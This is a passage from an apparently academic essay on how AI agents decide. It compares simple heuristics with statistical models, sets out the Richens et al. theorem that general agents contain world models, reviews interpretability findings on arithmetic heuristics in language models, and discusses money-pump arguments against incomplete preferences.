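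Take-the-best resembles the lexicographic orderings that give one objective absolute priority, but it ranks cues by how good they are as evidence rather than by how much anyone cares about them. All of these tests scored predictions against a correct answer, so they support using heuristics to estimate the 2% in the vaccine case but have little bearing on w.

### Equal shares

Investors face a problem closer to the delivery agent's, because they have to act on their estimates. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money between assets for someone who cares only about the average return and how much it varies. His method requires each asset's expected return and how the assets' returns move together. A simple alternative is to divide the money equally.

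DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, tested equal division against 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to correct for estimation errors. Each month they fitted every model to the previous 60 or 120 months and recorded what its portfolio earned in the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the standard deviation of that excess. The table compares equal division with Markowitz's method, first fitted to the whole period's data and then only to past data.

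| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz with past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

None of the 14 models did consistently better than equal shares. DeMiguel and colleagues explain why with an example of two assets that both return 8% a year and move almost exactly together. The best division is half and half. But if an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, Markowitz's method would put 635% of her money into it, funded by selling the second asset short. The one-point error does far more damage than splitting the money equally could.

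They also calculated how many months of data Markowitz's method would need before it could be expected to beat equal shares. The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), gives around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50. Gigerenzer has restated the second figure as "about five hundred years". Collins quotes that passage in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, then warns that the research behind it is messier.

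The 3,000-month figure depends heavily on how much better the best possible portfolio is than equal shares. It is based on monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the best possible portfolio and 0.12 for equal shares. If the ratios were 0.40 and 0.20, a little over 200 months would be enough for 25 assets.

Some models also did well with less drastic simplifications. One ignored expected returns, the hardest inputs to estimate, but still used the way returns move together and limited extreme positions. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in all but two of the data sets, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. By contrast, a Bayesian method meant to correct the estimates did only slightly better than Markowitz's. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal division only as a benchmark and do not recommend it. Their results favour leaving out the inputs that the data can't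 support, whether a few or all of them.

### One number against Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were due to flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. The model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual winter season. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The company closed the service in 2015.

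Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only one number. The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the share in the latest official report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule is always about a week behind, but the share changes little in a week. It also adapted to swine flu at once because it didn't use data from earlier winters, which would have been misleading.

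A regression fitted to the same official number did just as well as the rule. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the figures as first published, before health authorities revised them, the regression was slightly ahead, with an error of 0.24 against 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of fresh official data than for the value of simplicity. Google's model relied on searches, which people also make out of curiosity when flu is in the news.

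Their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) tests a compromise that adds 44% of the latest change to the latest figure. If the share rose from 2% to 3% last week, the original rule predicts 3% and the compromise predicts 3.44%. The compromise reduced the average error only slightly.

### Stable and unstable worlds

Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain these results with what they call the unstable-world principle. They argue that complex algorithms do well where the future resembles the past, as in chess, Go and face recognition, and that simple rules do well where the future may differ in ways nobody can predict, as in policing, sport and business. Savage made a similar distinction when he limited his theory to small worlds.

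The best evidence for the principle comes from cases where someone can measure stability separately from how well the forecasts do. William Sherden's 1998 review of economic forecasting found that economists predicted steady quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, but predicted volatile ones such as interest rates worse. The two were about equally accurate on economic growth. Without a separate measure of stability, the principle could become circular, since people could call any world unstable after a simple rule had won there.

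Managers at an airline assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This rule of thumb misclassified 23% of customers, against 27% for a statistical model fitted to their purchases. At a clothing firm the error rates were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD shop the two methods tied. A later study tested a rule of the same kind on 60 data sets about events that may or may not recur, such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. The rule predicted better than random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

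In most of these comparisons, the complex model learned only from the data set in question, which is where variance does the most harm. Ben Taieb and Taylor, two of the commentators on the flu paper, suggested that a model trained on many data sets at once might beat simple rules even in fast-changing conditions. In the vaccine case, such a model could learn how rain, gradients and old trucks affect losses from thousands of other roads, as well as from the 50 trips on this one. Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed in 2022 that this needed systematic testing. Large language models learn from a far wider range of material, so even if take-the-best beats regression or random forests, that is weak evidence that it would beat a large language model.

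Simple rules are also transparent, an advantage that doesn't depend on their accuracy. The clinic's staff can understand, remember and check a rule such as "use last week's figure", and they can see when it is about to fail. Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that people have a right to this kind of transparency when a model affects their health or legal position.

### Agents that cannot foresee the long run

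Thorstad and Mogensen extend the case for heuristics to choices whose most important effects nobody can ever score. They start from the view that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its effects on the distant future, because so many people may live then. Even getting up early could matter for centuries by changing whom you meet and what you achieve, but you have no idea whether the change would be for the better. Thorstad and Mogensen call this cluelessness, and it seems to leave people either unable to make ordinary decisions or obliged to spend years modelling each one.

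They argue that rules for sets of probabilities don't help. When the possibilities range from astronomical suffering to a flourishing galaxy, a rule based only on the best and worst expected utilities ignores everything in between. A more permissive rule allows any action that is best under at least one probability in the set, which lets a clueless agent do almost anything, including spend the day poisoning pigeons.

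Their solution is to separate the question of what to do from the question of how to decide. The two can come apart. If Frank buys the shares with the highest expected utility because mysterious voices told him to, he has made the right choice in an irrational way. Someone can likewise decide in a rational way without knowing which option is best. Thorstad and Mogensen think the right procedure is fairly clear in three cases:

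- With a billion dollars to give away, you should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects.
- With $500, you should hand the decision to a better-equipped organisation or, if you can't, use a rough model.
- When deciding whether to get out of bed, you should gather no evidence and think briefly about the short term.

Rules of thumb are justified partly because deliberating takes time and effort, and partly by the bias-variance argument, since a model of the distant future needs many variables and many assumptions that the data barely constrain. Nobody has observed the effects of early rising over a thousand years, so nobody can check such a model's predictions.

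The appeal to low stakes is awkward for them, because if long-term effects dominate the value of almost every option, the stakes of getting up early are enormous too. Their better argument is that the effects are unpredictable, since more thought is worthless if it can't improve the choice, however much depends on it. But the lack of observations is a problem for both sides. Take-the-best is well regarded because researchers could score its predictions, and no one can score a short-term rule on its long-term results. At most, the argument shows that we don't yet have grounds to trust an elaborate model of the far future either.

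### Choosing the rule

The main objection to heuristics is that each one works only in some environments, so somebody has to know which rule to use where. An agent that bases its predictions on the latest figure will do well with flu, but badly with ice cream sales if it gets new figures only every six months. If choosing the right rule takes a detailed understanding of the environment, the agent still needs a model.

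Gigerenzer and his colleagues call this research programme the study of ecological rationality, and they have proved some of the conditions. In 4 of the 20 data sets, each cue's weight in the linear model was larger than all the later weights combined, as in 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Later cues can then never outweigh an earlier one, so a weighted sum with the cues in the same order does no better than take-the-best. An agent can check another condition just by counting, without understanding anything about the roads. Take-the-best usually beats tallying when there are few cues for the number of options, for example five or fewer for 32 options. When there are many cues, tallying has the advantage because many weak cues can correct the errors of a strong one.

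Agents can also learn which rule to use. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants played bank consultants who had to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. After 24 pairs without feedback, they started getting feedback on whether their choices were right. Take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum did for the other. The first group's choices moved towards take-the-best and the second group's moved away from it, although nobody had told them about either method. An AI agent may pick up rules in the same way during training, and researchers have found that neural networks can contain heuristics nobody programmed into them.

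This reply works best where the agent makes similar choices many times and soon learns whether it was right. A designer can also try several rules on past data and keep the best. But Katsikopoulos and colleagues warn that success on held-back data from the same period doesn't show how well a method will handle something new, such as swine flu. On a newly opened road, the delivery agent would have no feedback, and could choose a rule only by judging which familiar road the new one most resembles.

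## The case that general competence requires an accurate model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further than most defenders of heuristics and argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting needs no internal representation of it. The baseball player who keeps the angle of his gaze constant works this way, because he watches the ball instead of predicting its path. Engineers have since built many model-free agents, which learn what to do without explicitly learning what will happen next. Richens and colleagues concede that these agents' success at a wide range of tasks largely supports Brooks.

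But the baseball player has only one goal. If someone asked him to let the ball bounce twice before catching it, or to point to where it would land, the gaze heuristic wouldn't help him. Richens and colleagues prove that, in one class of environments, an agent that does well at enough different goals must have learned how the environment responds to its actions.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

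The environment in the theorem has a finite set of states and at least two actions. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability of moving to each other state. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or to take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence with a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a robot can deal with a faulty machine either by completing a series of repairs or by finding an engineer.

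The agent's failure rate, δ (delta), measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal of depth n or less. The argument makes no assumption about how the agent works, except that it never chooses at random, or about whether its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory.

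Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The model's error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it fails no more often than that on long enough goals.

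### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to find out what the delivery agent knows about the 2% chance of losing a load on Route A. The agent must make 100 trips on that route, and before setting off it must switch on either its headlights or its hazard lights. It succeeds if it chooses the headlights and loses at most k loads, or chooses the hazard lights and loses more than k. Since the agent has no control over the losses, it should choose the lights that match the more likely result.

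| k | Chance of at most k losses | Chance of more than k losses | Best choice | Choice if the agent believes the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 87% | More than k | More than k |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | More than k | More than k |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | At most k | More than k |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | At most k | At most k |

An agent that knows the true risk switches sides when k reaches 2, which matches a risk of 2 losses in 100 trips, or 2%. An agent that believes the risk is 3% switches when k reaches 3. When k is 2, it therefore settles for a 32% chance of success although 68% was available, so its failure rate, δ, cannot be as low as 0.1. An agent with a δ of 0.6 could make this mistake, so the estimate of the agent's believed risk is less certain when δ is higher.

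The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome without looking inside the agent. This requires only a small set of goals, so Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a few simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to pursue any goal in the same environment.

In the original vaccine case, an observer couldn't separate the agent's values from its expectations. Here the observer sets the goal, so the agent's choice depends only on what it expects to happen.

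Savage's theory also derives probabilities from choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds, rather than that its choices are consistent.

### How accurate the model has to be

The table gives the largest error that the theorem allows when δ is 0.1.

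| True probability | Depth of goals | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 24 |
| 50% | 1,001 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 101 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 101 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 0.5 |

If an event has a 50% chance of happening, an agent that can handle only 11 sub-goals may have little idea of that probability, while one that can handle 1,001 must know it quite well. The delivery agent needs to know the risk on Route A to within 0.6 percentage points, because when w is 200 the better route changes at a risk of 2.6%. The theorem guarantees this accuracy only if the agent can handle goals with a depth of about 1,200.

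In the last three rows, the allowed error is larger than the risk. At a depth of 101, the proof's goals cover 50 trips. If the true risk is 1%, there is about a 60% chance of no losses in 50 trips, so an agent that thinks losses are impossible would still be right to choose "no losses". The observer would conclude that the risk was zero.

Some other goals would expose this mistake. Suppose the agent has to make 50 safe deliveries in a row by either road. If it always takes Route A because it thinks the road has no risk, it will succeed about 60% of the time, while Route B, with its 0.1% risk, would give it a 95% chance. But if the risk were 0.1% on Route A and zero on Route B, an agent that always took Route A would still do 95% as well as the best possible agent. With a δ of 0.1, it would never need to learn about the danger. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need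 not learn transitions that are rare enough.

This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to weigh risks, because a rare danger can matter more than all the common ones. The theorem only counts how often the agent achieves its goals, so a failure caused by an epidemic counts the same as one caused by a flat tyre. An agent could meet the theorem's standard while knowing nothing about the one-in-a-million epidemic that changed the choice of route in the earlier example.

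### Short-sighted agents

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it cares only about the next state. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. If all that matters is whether today's load arrives, the agent should take Route B if its risk is 0.1% and the other road's is 2%, and also if the risks are 1% and 20%.

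The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can learn nothing about those probabilities from the agent's choices.

This result depends on goals being all-or-nothing. A delivery agent that must also weigh hours and dollars has to know whether the risk on Route A is above or below 2.6%, even if it makes only one trip. Knowing this requires far less than an accurate model, but more than a ranking of the two roads by safety.

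### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents gathered experience by moving at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

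| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Longer goals reduced it much less when the agents had only 500 steps of experience, presumably because the agents had learned little that a more detailed test could reveal. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the procedure still worked reasonably well on average.

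However, each of these agents built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from such an agent's choices, but the claim that a model-free agent must also have learned one depends on the proof.

### What changes in an open-ended environment

An open-ended environment violates several of the theorem's assumptions. Its states cannot all be listed, so the agent has no complete table of probabilities to learn. The probabilities can also change, as they would if a bridge on Route A began to crack.

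The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is just as restrictive, because it rules out permanent losses. If a child dies after missing a dose, no action leads back to the state in which the child was alive. The proof needs this assumption because the agent has to return to the depot before each of its 100 trips. The proof therefore doesn't cover one-off decisions, where Knight thought numerical probabilities were least meaningful.

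*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin for each either-or goal would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the road, so the extended theorem requires δ to be below one half. It also allows somewhat larger errors. For an event with a probability of 50%, a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 1,001, the largest error rises from 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

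The second is that the agent can always see which state it is in. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same. In the proof, the agent has to think only about its first action, which commits it to one side of the either-or goal. After that it can wander at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make every trip it needs to. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

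The result also depends on how the goals are worded. Suppose the delivery agent cannot see into the cold box and relies on a green light meant to show that the vaccines are cold enough. It has to know how often vaccines spoil if its goal is to deliver usable ones, but if its goal is to arrive with the light on, it only has to know about the light, which may be faulty. Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about its own observations may not need to know the true probabilities. This matters in practice because people often train and test agents on what they can measure.

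Cifuentes also simplifies the goals so that each offers only two alternatives, such as losing the load on the next trip or making s safe trips in a row. An agent that knows the risk is 2% should prefer the safe trips as long as s is at most 193, while one that believes it is 3% should prefer them only up to 115. The choices of a less versatile agent can therefore still reveal an accurate model. The environment must still be finite and unchanging, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

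### Knowledge in pieces

Real agents may also be unable to meet the theorem's standard. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot keep to one failure rate for goals of every depth. For any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. The proof covers agents that never choose at random and consider only their current state and goal.

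Small errors can compound over a long task. If an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of completing each stage, it has only about 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 independent stages. The theorem guarantees an accurate model only for agents that do well on long goals, where a small weakness most reduces the chance of success.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about a single transition if it does well on goals that depend on that transition. For a 1% risk, with n at 101 and δ at 0.1, their formula allows an error of about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.5. The agent can be ignorant of everything else, just as a truck driver may know exactly how snow affects a mountain pass but know nothing about the ferry timetable.

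An experiment tested this in a maze with 625 states. The agent planned with a model built from limited experience, and a procedure identified the transitions the agent had learned well. When a key and a door were at these transitions, the agent usually found a nearly optimal path to both. When a pen and paper were at transitions the procedure had not identified, the agent often got stuck in a loop.

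In practice, the procedure requires the true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, to compare with the agent's choices. The owner of the delivery agent could use it to check what the agent knows about a road with thousands of recorded trips, but not about a newly opened road, where she would most like to know whether to trust the agent.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that an agent cannot be guaranteed to do well on long goals in an open-ended environment if it cannot learn how that environment works. Training an agent to be competent across the real world must then be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. They expect agents will have to keep learning as they go, at a pace limited by how fast they can interact with their surroundings.

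A defender of heuristics can accept all of this. Take-the-best beat regression when both methods had the same limited data. The theorem instead compares an agent with the best possible agent, which acts as if it knew every probability. With 50 trips' worth of data, perhaps no method can come close to that ideal, and a simple rule may be the best one available. The theorem does count against the hope that a few simple rules could make an agent competent at almost everything without learning how the world works.

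Like AIXI, the agent in the theorem gets its goals from somebody else, so even a perfect model would not determine the value of w.

### Rules of thumb inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside trained networks to see how they produce their answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B, do simple arithmetic. They found something between a general method of subtraction, which would be something like a small world model of numbers, and a list of answers memorised from the training data.

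They began by locating the parts of each network that did the arithmetic. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed, that component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons) were enough.

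Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the answer to a subtraction problem was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely to be the model's answer. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

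They then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29% from an initial 95%. It fell by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because several rules contribute to each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem did far more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons.

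The model made errors because the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was too weak, not because too few rules covered the problem. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. In Pythia-6.9B, for which training records are public, the rules already accounted for most of the model's performance at the earliest stage with good arithmetic, and they developed gradually from there. There was no sign that the model had first learned a general method and then abandoned it.

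These findings may not apply to every network. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it cannot easily work digit by digit as people do on paper. The models also had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues cite other studies in which small networks trained only on a simpler kind of arithmetic learned a proper algorithm. They also caution that they defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the network.

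A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello may both model the board and rely on heuristics. Richens and colleagues cite a 2022 study of this network as evidence that model-free systems learn implicit world models, because researchers could work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues cite a later analysis, which found that the network predicts moves using many separate heuristics. Both can be true, since the network may keep track of the board using a large set of local rules.

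### Predicting orbits without Newton

Good predictions don't show which pattern a network has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test based on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. The researchers repeatedly train a network on small artificial data sets that are consistent with a proposed world model, then examine its predictions for inputs not in those sets. If the network has learned that world model, these predictions should follow the same structure.

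They applied the test to networks trained on planetary orbits. Orbits obey Newton's laws, so a network that had learned those laws should use them in related problems, such as working out the forces between planets. The networks predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem, partly because the networks had learned only to predict and had not shown that they could achieve a wide range of goals. The theorem and the orbit study also define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues define it as a set of accurate probabilities for what happens next, so a network that always predicted a planet's next position would qualify even if it contained nothing resembling gravity. The orbit study tested whether the networks had learned the underlying law, which would still apply if the planets had different masses or someone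 asked a different question.

An agent in an open-ended environment needs something closer to the second kind of model. Accurate probabilities of losing a load on every known road don't help it with a new road unless it has also learned why loads get lost.

### Encoding a model without computing with one

An agent's behaviour can contain all the information in a model even if the agent never uses a model to decide. Suppose the delivery agent carries a printed card with instructions for the 100-trip test. The card lists hazard lights for k = 0 and k = 1, and headlights for every higher number. Anyone who reads the card can work out that the risk is about 2%. But the agent only has to find the right line, and whoever wrote the card may have found the right answers by trial and error, without ever estimating the risk.

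Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, since they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model but do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. Zhu also accepts that a policy can contain an implicit model, and adds that learning a policy doesn't necessarily involve explicit world modelling. When Richens and colleagues say that there is no model-free path to general agents, they mean that a general agent must learn the information a model contains, whatever form it stores it in.

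The form still matters when the world changes. If roadworks raise the risk on Route A to 3%, an agent that plans with a model can change one number and recalculate. An agent that relies on cards needs a new line for k = 2 and new lines on every other card that involves Route A. Until it has them all, some of its choices will fit the new risk and others the old one.

Cards also become impractical as the number of goals grows. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals in the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. No agent could store a separate answer for each, so a very versatile agent must work out answers from more compact knowledge. That knowledge might be a single explicit model, but it could also be a large set of reusable rules like those that language models use for arithmetic.

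An observer who sees the agent only on familiar roads may not be able to tell which method it uses. A better test is to tell the agent about the roadworks and then give it several goals that involve Route A. If all its choices change in the right way without further practice, it is probably working them out from a shared estimate of the risk. If it has to relearn each choice separately, it is probably using something more like the cards.

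## Whether an agent without a single scale can be exploited

An agent that leaves two options unranked rejects the completeness axiom. The usual objection is that a trader could offer such an agent a series of swaps, none of which it has a reason to refuse, and leave it with something worse than it had at the start. Philosophers call this a money pump. If money pumps work on every agent without a single scale, an AGI that avoids such losses must have a single scale.

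### Preferences that go in a circle

The best-known money pump works on cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with mushroom again and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because he would have done strictly better by keeping the mushroom.

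Someone who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by buying the pineapple and stopping there. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a version that works even on people who plan ahead. Suppose you have the same preferences and are holding a slice of onion. A trader tells you that you will get these offers in order, and that accepting one ends the series:

1. Pay a penny and keep the onion.
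2. Swap the onion for pineapple.
3. Swap the onion for mushroom.

You would accept the third offer, since you prefer mushroom to onion. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting mushroom, so you would accept the pineapple. Refusing the first offer then means getting pineapple, so foresight leads you to pay the penny for a slice you could have kept by refusing every offer.

### A range of weights

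An agent can leave options unranked without having cyclic preferences. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann studied agents that satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, but not completeness. He showed that at least one utility function agrees with all of such an agent's strict preferences, although it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences exactly:

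A is at least as good as B if and only if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

Wang's ensemble of reward models uses much the same rule. Ordinary expected utility theory is the case where the set has one member.

Suppose the owner of the delivery agent thinks any w from 100 to 500 is reasonable. Route A's lead over Route B is 5 − 0.019w points, so it falls from +3.1 at w = 100 to −4.5 at w = 500.

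| Situation | A's lead at w = 100 | At w = 300 | At w = 500 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes | +3.1 | −0.7 | −4.5 | None |
| Route A costs $100 less | +4.1 | +0.3 | −3.5 | None |
| Route B costs $500 more | +8.1 | +4.3 | +0.5 | Route A |
| Chance of loss on A is 8% | −2.9 | −18.7 | −34.5 | Route B |

Making Route A free doesn't settle the choice, so the owner's preferences pass the small improvement test. They also aren't circular, so the pizza trader can't exploit her. If one option ranks above a second at every w in the range, and the second ranks above a third at every w, then the first also ranks above the third at every w.

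### A pump for unranked options

A different money pump could exploit agents like hers. Suppose the delivery agent holds a pass that lets the truck use Route A for free. A haulage company offers to swap the pass for a booking on Route B at the usual $300. The agent doesn't prefer the pass to the booking, so it may accept. The company then offers to swap that booking for one on Route A at the usual $100. The agent doesn't prefer the Route B booking to this one, so it may accept again. It ends up with the same route and risk as before, but is $100 worse off.

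No agent with a fixed w would make both swaps, because the first is acceptable only if w is at least 316 and the second only if w is at most 263.

The pizza eater prefers what he gets at every step, while the delivery agent only has no objection to each swap. Gustafsson calls the second kind of money pump non-forcing and considers it a poor way to make money. If the agent tosses a coin over each offer, it makes both swaps only a quarter of the time. It might accept only the first swap, in which case the company has sold it a booking on Route B.

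Even so, an agent that sometimes throws away $100 has a problem. A defender of incomplete preferences has to explain how the agent can avoid such losses without adopting a single w.

### Refusing anything worse than an earlier option

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The delivery agent can still give up its free pass for Route B, but it must then refuse Route A at $100, because that is worse than the pass. Since it doesn't prefer Route A at $100 to Route B, refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards.

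Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy forced the agent to take option A when a better option, B, was still on offer. The policy must have ruled out B because B is worse than some option C that the agent had turned down. By transitivity, A is also worse than C. Everything the agent could still get was therefore worse than C, and an agent with foresight would not have turned C down.

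The policy works less well without that foresight. Suppose the agent swaps the free pass for Route B, and then a landslide closes Route B. The agent can now pay $100 for Route A or leave the vaccines at the depot. Both are worse than the pass, so the policy taken literally forbids both, even though the agent should obviously pay the $100. Thornley can reply that the loss comes from not knowing about the landslide, since an agent with a w of 400 would have made the same swap and suffered the same loss. But agents in an open-ended environment will seldom know all their future options, so they would need a looser version of the policy.

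The agent also needs to remember what it has refused. If its operator replaces it halfway through with a copy that has no record of the refusal, the copy may accept the second swap.

### Should past options matter?

The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. Suppose two delivery agents each hold a booking on Route B and can pay $100 to switch to Route A. One once had a free pass and the other didn't. The policy requires the first to refuse the switch but lets the second accept it, although both face the same roads, prices and risks from then on.

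Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. So once the free pass is gone, it is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. If the agent ends up with Route A at full price, it should regret giving up the pass, since in the second swap it gave up nothing it preferred to what it got.

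An agent that accepts this principle could protect itself by refusing the first swap. Gustafsson has a pump for that agent as well. It starts with the free pass and knows that it will get these offers, with the series ending if it accepts one:

1. Pay $10 and keep the pass.
2. Pay $20 and keep the pass.
3. Swap the pass for Route B at $300.
4. Swap the pass for Route B at $310.

The agent has no preference between the pass and Route B at $310, so it doesn't trust itself to refuse the fourth offer. Accepting that offer would leave it worse off than accepting the third, and keeping the pass would be no better than accepting the third, so it would accept the third as a precaution. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between paying $20 and taking Route B, and it could do either. So it pays $10 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $20, although it could have kept the pass for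 nothing by refusing all four offers.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't need these precautions. It knows it won't pay $20 after refusing to pay $10, or pay $310 for Route B after refusing to pay $300. Gustafsson's money pump therefore works only on agents that ignore options they have already turned down.

Separability has some appeal as a rule of rationality, because people waste money when they dwell on sunk costs, but it is less convincing as a prediction about AGI. Engineers can give an agent a record of its past offers, and an agent that loses money by ignoring that record has a reason to use it. Thornley points out that Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, while people who worry about AI need to know what advanced systems will do.

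### Losses without a trader

An agent can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert turns down a chance to save a life for $400,000 but spends $600,000 to save another, he could have saved more people with the same money. Yudkowsky concludes that Robert must behave as if he puts a consistent price on a life, even if he would never name one. Yudkowsky allows an exception for options too big or too indivisible to fit the remaining budget.

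The delivery agent's owner has a similar problem, though she doesn't have Robert's single goal. Suppose the agent has equally important deliveries on Monday and Tuesday, and it knows that Route A will be free on Monday and cost $100 on Tuesday. With w anywhere from 100 to 500, it has no preference between the routes on either day. If it takes Route B on Monday and Route A on Tuesday, it pays $400. Taking them in the opposite order would cost $300, with the same total risk and travel time.

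Thornley's policy prevents this if the agent applies it to both days together. After taking Route B on Monday, it has to take Route B on Tuesday too. But each choice now restricts the others. If the agent plans a long series of such deliveries at many different prices, its choices must nearly fit a single w, because otherwise it could rearrange them and save money.

This gives the agent a good reason to trade at a consistent rate, but not to believe that the rate is correct. A w of 150 would avoid the waste just as well as a w of 450. The simplest solution is to pick a number in the range, say 300, and use it whenever the owner has no preference. An agent that does this can't lose money to the haulage company and doesn't need to remember past offers. But it will no longer tell the owner which choices she would find hard, and an observer could easily mistake the 300 for her considered view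 of what a load is worth.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

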